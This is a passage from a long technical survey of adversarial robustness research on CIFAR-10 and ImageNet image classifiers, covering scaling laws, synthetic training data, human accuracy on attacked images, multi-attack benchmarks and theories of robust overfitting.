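0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695

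which converts to 73.6%. The network actually scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The formula was slightly pessimistic, given the usual one-point difference between the attacks, but it was close. About four fifths of the predicted loss is the floor, which neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality would reduce.

The formula also predicted the loss well on two sets of images that Bartoldson and colleagues had kept out of the fit. It failed on the worst set, which needed a more complicated formula to account for networks overfitting sooner when their images are poor. They also excluded small networks with very large training sets from the fit, because those networks did worse than the formula predicted.

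### Better use of the same compute

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training run takes 7,822 · N · D operations, where N is the number of weights and D counts images. The usual estimate for a language model is 6 · N · D, where D counts words or parts of words. Attacking every image accounts for a factor of nine of the difference. Most of the rest arises because WideResNets apply each weight at many positions in the image.

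With this estimate, the formula gives the best network size for any compute budget. When image quality is high, N and D should grow at about the same rate. With poor images, Bartoldson and colleagues found it better to use most of the extra compute for a larger network, because adding more images of the same quality helped less. For the best images, every version of their law implied that the 2023 record network was too large for the amount of its training data.

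They tested this by training new networks:

| Network | Parameters | Compute | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 267 million | 1 | 70.69% | 93.25% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | About 1 | 71.59% | 93.11% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | About 7 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

With the same training compute, a network less than a third the size had almost one point higher robust accuracy, and it takes less compute to run once trained. Another network matched the 2023 score with 20% less compute, and a third network reached 71.7% without training on any real CIFAR-10 images.

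The efficient small network is the fairest baseline for measuring the effect of the record run's extra compute. The record run used seven times as much compute and scored 2.1 points higher, a gain of about 2.5 points per tenfold increase. That is better than the 1.4 points per tenfold increase on Debenedetti's curve, but the record run already needed about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations for a benchmark of small images in ten classes.

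### The ceiling near 90%

If the network and the training set both become infinitely large, only E′ remains, and it depends on the quality of the images. Putting the fitted constants into the formula gives these limits:

| FID of the training images | Highest possible robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|
| 14.26 | 70% |
| 6.79 | 76% |
| 2.48 | 82% |
| 1.65 (best available) | 84% |
| 0 (hypothetical) | 90% |

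The predicted ceiling near 90% assumes a perfect image generator. With the best generator in the study, the ceiling is about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues define human level as the accuracy of three of the researchers in labeling the attacked images, which was also about 90%.

They estimate that reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with perfect images. 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time would need about 3,000 years to do this. The total is about 700 million times the compute of their record run and 4 billion times that of the largest run in the main fit. Under the formula, the best use of this compute would be to train a network with about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images.

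No fit can give a precise extrapolation that far, and this one is especially sensitive to the fitted constants because the curve is almost flat near its ceiling. With the published constants, 10³⁰ operations give 88.7%, and even unlimited compute gives only 89.8%. When Bartoldson and colleagues put the excluded small networks back into the fit, E rose from 0.48 to 0.49, which lowers the ceiling to 89.0%. Their more complicated formula has E = 0.52, which gives a ceiling of 86.8% under the same conversion, so no amount of compute would reach human level. The estimate is good evidence that scaling this method won't solve the benchmark, but the exponent of 30 is unreliable.

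The formula is more useful for nearer targets. Reaching 80% robust accuracy with the best available images would take around 7 × 10²⁴ operations, almost 5,000 times as many as the record run. With perfect images, it would take about 6 × 10²¹, or four times as many as the record run. These figures are rough because the constants are rounded, but like the leaderboard's history since 2020, they suggest that a better image generator would help far more than additional compute.

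Even so, an FID of zero would not guarantee perfect training data. Researchers usually compute FID against the real training images, so a program that copied those 50,000 images would score zero while adding nothing new to the training set.

### Similarity between synthetic and test images

The gains from synthetic data may be partly specific to the CIFAR-10 test images. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that synthetic training images were more similar to the test set than the original training images were. Synthetic data helped most on the test images with the closest synthetic matches. Training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, gave robust accuracy comparable to training on all of them.

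Pan and colleagues argue that this happens naturally when a generator makes enormous numbers of images, because some will fall close to any given test image even if no one leaks the test set. The generator behind the 2023 record was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images.

Choosing the images for the 1% result requires looking at the test set, so a researcher without the test images would still have needed the full collection. Dense coverage of the possible images is a legitimate way for a model to become robust. The coverage becomes a problem if the generator covers CIFAR-10's style of picture much better than other photographs of the same ten classes. In that case, D in the scaling law partly measures how densely the synthetic images surround this one test set, and the predicted gains would be smaller on other test sets.

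Training on generated images also improves defences whose robustness is mathematically proven. *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* reports substantial gains for these defences, although they scale differently from ordinary adversarial training. A weak attack can't inflate the proven results, but the proofs cover only the test images, so the gains don't resolve Pan's objection.

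### AdvXL and the ImageNet record

Results on ImageNet are much more encouraging. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* by Wang used a method called AdvXL to train a vision transformer with one billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. The network reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network in the paper's comparison.

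Attacking billions of full-size pictures would have been too expensive, so AdvXL splits the training into two stages.

1. **A long, cheap stage.** The pictures are only 112 by 112 pixels, or 84 by 84 for the largest networks, and the attack takes one or two steps. At 112 by 112 the network processes a quarter as many patches as at full size.
2. **A short, expensive stage.** The pictures are 224 by 224 pixels and the attack takes three steps. This stage uses far fewer pictures, 38 million compared with 5.1 billion in the largest runs.

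On a smaller transformer, shrinking the images in the first stage cut its compute by 75% and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Robust accuracy barely changed with more attack steps in that stage, at 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% for one, two and three steps. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was 39.3%.

Web pictures have captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore trains the image network to match each picture to its caption, using a separate text network whose weights stay fixed. The attack changes the picture to make the match worse. To classify a picture, the system compares it with text for each of the 1,000 classes.

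The table shows how the results changed as Wang used larger networks, more data and longer training. All the networks also trained on ImageNet. Robust accuracy is measured against a 20-step PGD attack, and compute is relative to the first row.

| Vision transformer | Additional dataset | Pictures in the first stage | Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
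| Large | None | 256 million | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | None | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Large | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

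In the first three rows, as in Debenedetti's experiment, the data stays fixed while compute grows. Increasing compute elevenfold added only 2.4 points. Fitting the same kind of power law to the first and third rows gives an exponent of about 0.02, not far from Debenedetti's 0.01. Over the whole table, where data grows too, the exponent is about 0.06, and each tenfold increase in compute added about eight points.

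New images helped even without longer training. The Large network gained 1.4 points when Wang added ImageNet-21K but kept the number of images processed during training the same. The extra data also increased the benefit of using a larger network. The Huge network beat the Large one by 0.2 points with ImageNet alone and by 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K added.

In these runs, robust accuracy rose by 15.7 points from the first row to the last, while clean accuracy rose by 10.3. Scale therefore narrowed the gap on ImageNet, provided that every training image was attacked.

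For the final results, Wang added a short training stage with images of 336 by 336 pixels. The Huge network then scored 69.8% under AutoAttack, and the one-billion-parameter network, ViT-g, scored 71.0%. Both had a clean accuracy of 83.9%, five points above the previous robust record holder in the comparison. ViT-g used about 12 times as much compute as that record holder. Wang estimates that ViT-g would have needed about 250 times as much without the savings from the two stages.

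The larger images probably account for a small part of the gain. One of the earlier networks in the comparison rose from 57.7% to 59.4% when its developers tested it at 320 by 320 pixels instead of 224 by 224.

The improvement also carried over to attacks that the network had not trained against. Under a limit on the total size of the change (ℓ2), ViT-g scored 70.4%, about 14 points above the best earlier network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Under a limit on the sum of all the changes (ℓ1), it scored 46.7%, about 13 points above the earlier best. Gains this large suggest that the network had not merely adapted to one kind of attack.

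### Synthetic images on ImageNet

AdvXL depended on real images from the web. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used generated images and reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet. Earlier attempts to use synthetic data on this benchmark had brought only limited improvements.

They found that the loss began to oscillate during large training runs, which led to adversarial overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. They changed the training to reduce the oscillation, and they credit the final score to larger networks and more synthetic data.

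The half-point gain over AdvXL is too small to call a clear advance. If the test used RobustBench's usual 5,000 ImageNet images, the gain is 27 images, and the sampling error on a score of 71% is about 1.3 points either way. More importantly, training on generated images can match training on a billion web images, so the method that raised the CIFAR-10 record also works on a benchmark with 1,000 classes.

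### Why CIFAR-10 and ImageNet give different answers

Debenedetti's title seems to contradict AdvXL's results because the experiments scaled different things. Debenedetti's group mostly added compute, while AdvXL's experiments used about a thousand times as many distinct training images as before. When AdvXL's experiments added compute without adding data, the gains were almost as small as Debenedetti's.

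The two benchmarks were also at different stages in their use of extra data. The earlier leaders on ImageNet had trained on its standard 1.28 million pictures, leaving a great deal of web data unused. The leading CIFAR-10 networks were already using 50 million synthetic images before Bartoldson's group raised this to 300 million. CIFAR-10 had also seen a large gain from data in 2019 and 2020, when researchers added outside images. AdvXL's gain on ImageNet may be a later and larger version of that one-time gain.

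Differences in compute explain less. AdvXL's totals seem to count only forward passes. By Bartoldson's method of counting, the ViT-g run would total roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations, about twice as many as the CIFAR-10 record run. With similar compute, the ViT-g run gained eleven points over the previous best and the CIFAR-10 run gained about three.

The attack on CIFAR-10 is also stronger, with a budget of 8/255, twice the ImageNet budget. CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that a change of this size can obscure much of what they show, while an ImageNet picture has about 50 times as many pixel values. A ceiling near 90% on CIFAR-10 is therefore no reason to expect the same ceiling on ImageNet. Bartoldson and colleagues do not claim that the ceiling carries over, and they suggest repeating their study with transformers on ImageNet.

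Testing ImageNet classifiers on only 5,000 pictures adds some noise to each score, but nowhere near enough to explain a gain of eleven points.

Wang saw no sign of saturation in AdvXL, but the last run in the scaling table changed the network, the dataset and the length of training together, so its large gains could hide diminishing returns from any one of the three. A reliable ImageNet scaling law would need a grid of runs like Bartoldson's.

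### Compute shortage or true ceiling

Training larger networks in the same way would take a very long time to show whether robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a ceiling. The table compares two curves that start from the record run. The first is Bartoldson's formula with the best available images, which levels off at 84%. The second is a power law with no ceiling. It passes through the results of the networks that scored 71.59% and 73.71%, and on this curve each tenfold increase in compute removes about 9% of the remaining error.

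| Compute compared with the record run | With a ceiling of 84% | With no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 10 | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| 100 | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| 1,000 | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 81.7% | 84.9% |

The curves differ by less than a point even at a thousand times the compute. A choice of optimiser or a small coding difference can change a score by more than that, as Debenedetti's failed reproduction showed. The second curve also rests on only two networks, which is very little evidence. But if existing results fit both curves about equally well, they can't establish a ceiling by themselves. On both curves, scaling the current method improves robust accuracy very slowly, which is what matters in practice.

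Other experiments would distinguish between the explanations using much less compute. One is to repeat Bartoldson's grid with a smaller attack budget, such as 4/255. If the floor E falls sharply, the size of the permitted changes probably causes it. If E hardly moves, the cause is more likely to be the networks or the data.

Changing the architecture would also help. Bartoldson's constants come only from WideResNets, and transformers may have different ones. In 2025 a vision transformer reached 74.97% with 50 million distinct synthetic images, a sixth as many as the WideResNet record used. If a fit on transformers gave the same E, that would suggest that the ceiling near 90% comes from the benchmark, while a lower E would mean that it comes partly from WideResNets.

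A third check is to attack new synthetic images as well as the real test images. If a network does poorly on new images from the generator that made its training images, it needs more capacity or more training. If it does well on those but poorly on the real images, the problem is the generator. If it does well on both and fails only on images that people can't label either, more training can improve it very little.

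Work in 2026 has continued to focus on image generators. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) calls training on diffusion-generated images arguably the most effective approach so far. It also compares the internal features of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 networks with those of a diffusion model, and looks for ways to use diffusion models beyond producing more training images.

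*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which fixed its methods in advance, measured how much adversarial training text classifiers need to hold an attack's success rate to 10% or less while keeping accuracy on unaltered text within two points of its starting value. The compute required grew as model size to the power of 0.35 on one task and 0.40 on another. A model ten times larger needed about 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute for its defence, so the defence became a smaller share of total compute. The exponents are quite uncertain, with ranges of 0.15 to 0.54 and 0.24 to 0.55.

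The same test on images would be more informative than another record. Researchers could fix a target, such as 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and measure the least compute needed to reach it with each network size, generator and architecture. If the compute needed for 70% kept falling while the compute needed for 85% stayed out of reach, that would be much better evidence of a ceiling than extrapolating a curve by a factor of a billion.

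## Human performance and what the benchmark asks for

People, like networks, may be unable to reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, because some attacked pictures no longer show the object named in their label. Bartoldson's group put human accuracy on attacked pictures at about 90%, close to the ceiling their scaling law predicts. The benchmark is too easy in another respect, since it tests only one kind of attack.

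### The human test

Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their record network and saved the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network misclassified. Three team members labelled all of them over several days, at home or in the office. For each attacked picture, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered original. GPT-4 labelled the attacked pictures as a fourth rater.

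The average person got about 1,675 of the 2,629 right, or 64%, and GPT-4 got 1,160, or 44%. Nobody labelled the other 7,371 pictures, on which the network had withstood the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of those right, which gives

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

They then looked for pictures that had stopped showing their labelled class. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid pictures and 727 invalid ones. In 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 280, most of the raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, looks like a dog. The other invalid pictures show no clear object at all.

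Leaving out the 727 invalid pictures raises both scores:

| | All 10,000 pictures | 9,273 valid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The network classifies 7,371 pictures correctly in both columns, because it had failed on every picture that the raters removed. People still miss about 330 of the valid pictures.

### Weaknesses of the 90% estimate

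Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three raters from one research team are a very small sample. The assumption about the other 7,371 pictures is also generous. If people mislabelled 3% of them, the estimate would fall to about 88%.

A larger problem is that the 90% figure measures people's accuracy against an attack designed for a network. Measuring their robust accuracy the way a network's is measured would require the gradient of a person's loss, which nobody can compute. Attacks designed for one target are usually weaker against another, as they were against Mądry's network, so people's true worst-case accuracy is probably below 90%.

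The attack did not cause all of the raters' mistakes. The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it got 632 of the 2,629 pictures wrong even without an attack, and the sample contains many hard pictures. The raters' accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals. That implies they got 85–89% of the originals right, depending on whether the 25% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. They would then have mislabelled 300 to 400 of these pictures without any attack.

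Those 300 to 400 mistakes shouldn't lower the maximum accuracy a network can reach, since ordinary networks label over 99% of the unaltered test set correctly. Subtracting them leaves about 560 to 660 pictures, roughly 6% of the test set, that people mislabeled because of the attack.

### The gap with a lower ceiling

The network with the highest robust accuracy is 26.3 points below 100% but only 16.8 points below the human estimate. Using the human estimate as the target therefore reduces the shortfall by 36%. If we count only the images that people misclassify because of the attack, the reduction is 21–25%, so most of the shortfall remains either way.

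The lower ceiling also changes the picture of progress over time:

| Network | Points below 100% | Points below 90.46% |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry, 2018 | 56.0 | 46.4 |
| Gowal, 2020 | 34.1 | 24.6 |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | 26.3 | 16.8 |
| Wu, 2025 | 25.0 | 15.5 |

Since 2018, the distance to the target has shrunk by a factor of 3.0 with the human ceiling and 2.2 with a ceiling of 100%. Progress slowed after October 2020 under both. With the human ceiling, the distance fell by about 22% a year until then and about 10% a year from then until the summer of 2024. With a ceiling of 100%, the rates were 18% and 7%.

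Using one ceiling for every year is an approximation, because the attacked pictures depend on the network under attack. Attacks on weaker networks probably make fewer pictures hard for people to classify correctly, so the ceiling for Mądry's network is likely higher than 90%. For the same reason, a benchmark without invalid pictures would need new human labels for each network.

### Other attacks that fool people

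An earlier experiment fooled people only when they had very little time to look. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered the pictures to fool ten networks at once, with the networks' input blurred to imitate the human eye. The changes were as large as 32 levels out of 255, four times the CIFAR-10 budget.

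Of the 35 people who saw cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. To check that the changes weren't just making the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also added each pattern of changes upside down. Twenty-two of the 35 did worse with the pattern the right way up than upside down. People with unlimited time generally still saw the correct animal. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) again found that altered pictures influenced people's perception in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers.

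Attacks on robust networks have a much stronger effect on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet pictures to fool either an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. They showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine classes. The changes that fooled the ordinary network hardly affected people, while those that fooled the robust one changed about 90% of people's answers at the largest budget tested. When the attack aimed for a particular wrong class, people chose that class 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

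This helps explain why Bartoldson's raters struggled. To fool a robust network, an attack often has to change features that people use too. But the changes in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment were much larger than the ImageNet benchmark allows. The largest, spread evenly over the picture, would move each pixel value by about 20 levels, while the benchmark allows 4. It also took changes about twice as strong to shift people's answers as much as a comparable robust network's. The result therefore doesn't show that ImageNet scores have a ceiling near 90%.

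There is less evidence at the usual CIFAR budget of 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), which defends "Ensemble everything everywhere", describes a lecture audience that misread two attacked pictures in the same way as the model. This is weak evidence because it rests on two pictures and a short list of possible answers. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images was weak, and fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and possible answers.

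The most recent human study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), found large differences between people and robust networks. It used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently, for example as a lion and a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each of the four classifiers matched participants' choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time.

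The scores near 50% are partly a result of the test's design. The two classifiers give opposite answers to every picture, so exactly one matches each person's choice, and the four must average about 50% however human-like they are. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

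Robust networks and people therefore share some errors, but far from all. In Bartoldson's test, most people made the same mistake as the network on only about 280 of its 2,629 failures, or 11%.

### Robustness to several kinds of attack

Changing each pixel value by a few levels is only one way to alter a picture without changing what it shows. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Besides bounded changes to pixel values, the attacks included colour shifts, elastic distortions, small movements of pixels and changes to JPEG compression.

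Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compared each network with a small network trained specifically against the attack in question:

score = 100 × (accuracy of the tested network) / (accuracy of the specialist)

If the specialist keeps 60% accuracy under an attack and the tested network keeps 30%, the score is 50. The best average score over all 180 combinations was 67.76. The highest worst-case score, meaning a network's lowest result, was 3.30. No specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, so that network got at most 3.3% of pictures right under its worst attack, compared with 10% for random guessing.

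The network with the best average score was not among the top three in the worst case. Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest to resist, and no network scored above 38.48 on average against elastic distortions. These networks had trained on few or none of the test's attacks, so poor results are not surprising, but an attacker could also choose an attack the network had not trained on.

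Some methods that raise the usual robust accuracy did little to improve the worst-case score. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score to 69.14 but left the worst-case score about the same. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of elastic distortions. Among the four ResNets compared, the larger ones generally scored lower on both measures.

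The networks in this benchmark date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The AdvXL network on ImageNet, for example, also improved under two pixel limits that it hadn't trained against. But Talluri reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 networks under several types of attack. RobustBench's scores thus understate robustness by including invalid pictures, but they seem to overstate it much more by leaving out most kinds of attack.

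### Whether real attackers respect the budget

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that research on small pixel changes had little to do with security. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no convincing case. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen because the viewers don't mind, and an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

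The pixel budget is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it can change individual pixel values by far more than 8 levels. Mądry's defended network for handwritten digits had little robustness to other kinds of change. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, leaving the digits easy to read, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line at random across the picture also fooled the network, typically within six attempts.

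People can still recognize images after some large changes that fool networks. Zimmerli and colleagues showed six people pictures covered by the geometric masks that had been most effective against some of their classifiers. The people stayed above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level.

Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker can simply submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Bartoldson's defended network mislabels about one in 16 unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, while the best ordinary classifier mislabels about one in 330, so the defended network is less secure against this simple attack.

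Whether a defence is worth its cost in clean accuracy depends on how often attackers appear. Suppose that a share p of all pictures comes from attackers who keep to the budget, and that an ordinary network fails on every one of those. The defended network makes fewer mistakes overall when

p > c / (c + r)

Here c is the clean accuracy that the defence gives up and r is its robust accuracy. Mądry's 2018 network made fewer mistakes than the best ordinary network of the time only if attackers sent more than 21% of the pictures. The threshold is 7.6% for Bartoldson's network and 5.0% for Wu's 2025 vision transformer. Defences have become much easier to justify, though a system that is rarely attacked would still do better without a defence. The calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, but a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary error.

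Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of its argument. He noted that an attacker can find some errors reliably and reuse them against many models, so counting errors on ordinary test pictures isn't enough. He also defended work on small changes as basic research that might later help with security. He and his co-authors had meant the pixel budget as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions mostly trained directly on it, and they did not seem to carry over.

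Others value the problem because it is simple and still unsolved. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the gap between human and machine performance under attack as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, argues that progress has been slow even on robustness to small pixel changes, and that the newer problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

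The reply is a good one when a network fails the benchmark. An attacker who may make any change that preserves a picture's content can also make small changes. A network that fails on a fifth of the valid pictures under small changes will do at least as badly against that attacker, if the attacker knows as much about the network as the benchmark assumes. Real attackers often know less, and a website might ban them after one attempt. Success on the benchmark would prove much less than failure does, as the results from MultiRobustBench suggest.

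### Random changes instead of the worst one

Many systems face noise and wear more often than a deliberate attacker. For them, the share of possible changes that cause an error may matter more than whether any such change exists. Probabilistic robustness measures this share. For a picture x with label y, it is

PR(x) = average over random δ within the budget of 1[ f(x + δ) = y ]

Probabilistic robustness uses the formula for robust accuracy with an average in place of the minimum. If 990 of 1,000 random changes to a picture leave the answer correct, its probabilistic robustness is about 0.99, but the picture adds nothing to robust accuracy because at least ten changes cause an error.

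A stricter version of the measure is the share of pictures that are still classified correctly under at least 99% of random changes. Raising that threshold towards 100% moves the measure from the average case towards the worst case.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods using 229 networks and seven datasets. The table shows four of its ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The random changes are uniform noise of up to 0.03, which is almost exactly the usual 8/255, or up to 0.12. The last three columns count only pictures that the network labels correctly before any change.

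| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Average, noise 0.03 | Average, noise 0.12 | Pictures surviving 99% of noise at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 89.82% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 94.9% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 98.01% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 98.22% |

The ordinary network almost always withstands random noise at the usual budget, but AutoAttack fools it on every picture. Even the 99% threshold is much weaker than worst-case robustness, because if 1% of a picture's possible altered versions fool the network, an attacker has about 10³⁷⁷⁸ to choose from.

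Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and suggest that separate training methods for it may have little practical use. Their conclusion depends on leaving out the pictures that a network mislabels even without noise. Multiplying the noise score by clean accuracy roughly gives the share of all test pictures that the network labels correctly under noise. At 0.03, this is about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the one trained with PGD, so adversarial training makes the overall result worse. At 0.12, adversarial training improves the result, from about 45% for the ordinary network to 80% for the PGD-trained one.

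For mild noise, training with random noise is a better choice than PGD training. The resulting model classifies about 93% of all pictures correctly at a noise level of 0.03, and each pass through the training data takes 3 seconds, compared with 30 for PGD. Training with random noise gives no protection against AutoAttack.

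## Theories of why robustness is harder to learn

There are several theories of why worst-case robustness is so much harder to learn than clean accuracy, and they imply different remedies.

| Proposed cause | What should close the gap |
|---|---|
| Robust classifiers need more training examples | More data |
| Many useful patterns in pictures are easy to alter | Neither data nor size |
| Small networks can't fit the data smoothly | Larger networks |
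| Robustness learned in training carries over poorly to new pictures | Better training methods |
| The usual training loss demands too much smoothness | A different loss, plus more data |

### The number of examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made the case for data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their simplest model there are two classes, +1 and −1, and a "picture" is a list of d numbers:

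x = y · θ + noise

Here y is the label and θ is a fixed pattern, unknown to the learner, whose entries have magnitude about 1. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ = c · d^(1/4) for some small constant c. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and d^(1/4) is about 7.4, so the noise in any one value can be several times larger than the pattern's entry there.

Even so, one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get weights w, then labels each new picture by the sign of w · x. The pattern contributes about d to this sum, and the noise contributes about σ² · √d, which equals c² · d. If c is small, the pattern's contribution is larger than the noise's, so the sign usually gives the correct label.

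An attacker who can move every number by ε can lower the sum by ε times the total size of the weights. With one example the weights are mostly noise, so their total size is large. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√n, and the attack then costs roughly ε · d · σ/√n. To keep this below d, the learner needs about

n > ε² · σ² = c² · ε² · √d

The theorem gives the same rate. For ε up to 1/4, a constant times ε²√d examples is enough for a robust error of at most 1%. With fewer than another constant times ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly one half, about the same as guessing. The proof shows that so few examples leave the learner so uncertain about θ that the attacker can move its best estimates of the two class centres to the same point.

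The factor √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. These figures don't estimate how much more data the benchmarks need, because the constants are unknown and real pictures are not two noisy patterns. The data needed also depends heavily on the distribution. In the same paper's second model, every number is either +1 or −1, so rounding each one to the nearer value removes any attack with ε below 1, and one example is again enough. A rounding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

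Schmidt and colleagues also trained on subsets of real benchmarks. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

Later theory supports the √d gap in related settings. *Robust Alignment* (2026) proves that on the order of √d extra unlabelled examples can close it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that models that learn a task from examples in their input need one example for ordinary prediction and on the order of √d for robust prediction.

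*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than standard learning, beyond a constant factor, when the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution. This is compatible with Schmidt's result. Learning a linear classifier in d dimensions takes on the order of d examples for the hardest distributions, with or without an attacker. Schmidt's model is an unusually easy case for clean accuracy, and robustness raises the number of examples needed from one to √d, which is still well below d. Robustness therefore requires extra data for some distributions but not others, and nobody has proved which kind natural photographs belong to.

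Robust learning may also need no extra examples if a few failures are acceptable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, for some classes of problem, learning to resist all but a tiny share of changes to an input takes no more examples than ordinary learning.

### Robust overfitting

If training data is too scarce, a network should score much higher on training images than on test images, and this happens on CIFAR-10. The network that Schmidt and colleagues trained fully fitted the attacked training images but classified only 47% of the attacked test images correctly. It classified about 87% of the clean test images correctly, so most of the failure to generalise came from the attack.

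The difference grows if training continues too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry's training on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD. This accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then dropped to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. It is rare in ordinary networks, which researchers usually train for as long as they can.

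| Benchmark (ℓ∞) | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Stopping training when robust test accuracy peaked improved results as much as several years of new methods. Plain PGD training, stopped early, reached 57.7% under the attack used in the TRADES paper, which had reported 56.6% for its own method. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. Much of the nine-point rise on the leaderboard between Mądry's network and TRADES may therefore have come from the choice of stopping point. The two methods also scored similarly under AutoAttack, with 53.42% for Rice's network and 53.08% for TRADES, although Rice's network was twice as wide.

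Rice and colleagues tried the usual remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights and two ways of distorting the training pictures. None did significantly better than stopping training early, except adding 500,000 pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised a small network's best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%. Larger networks also reached higher robust accuracy at their peak, but they overfitted too.

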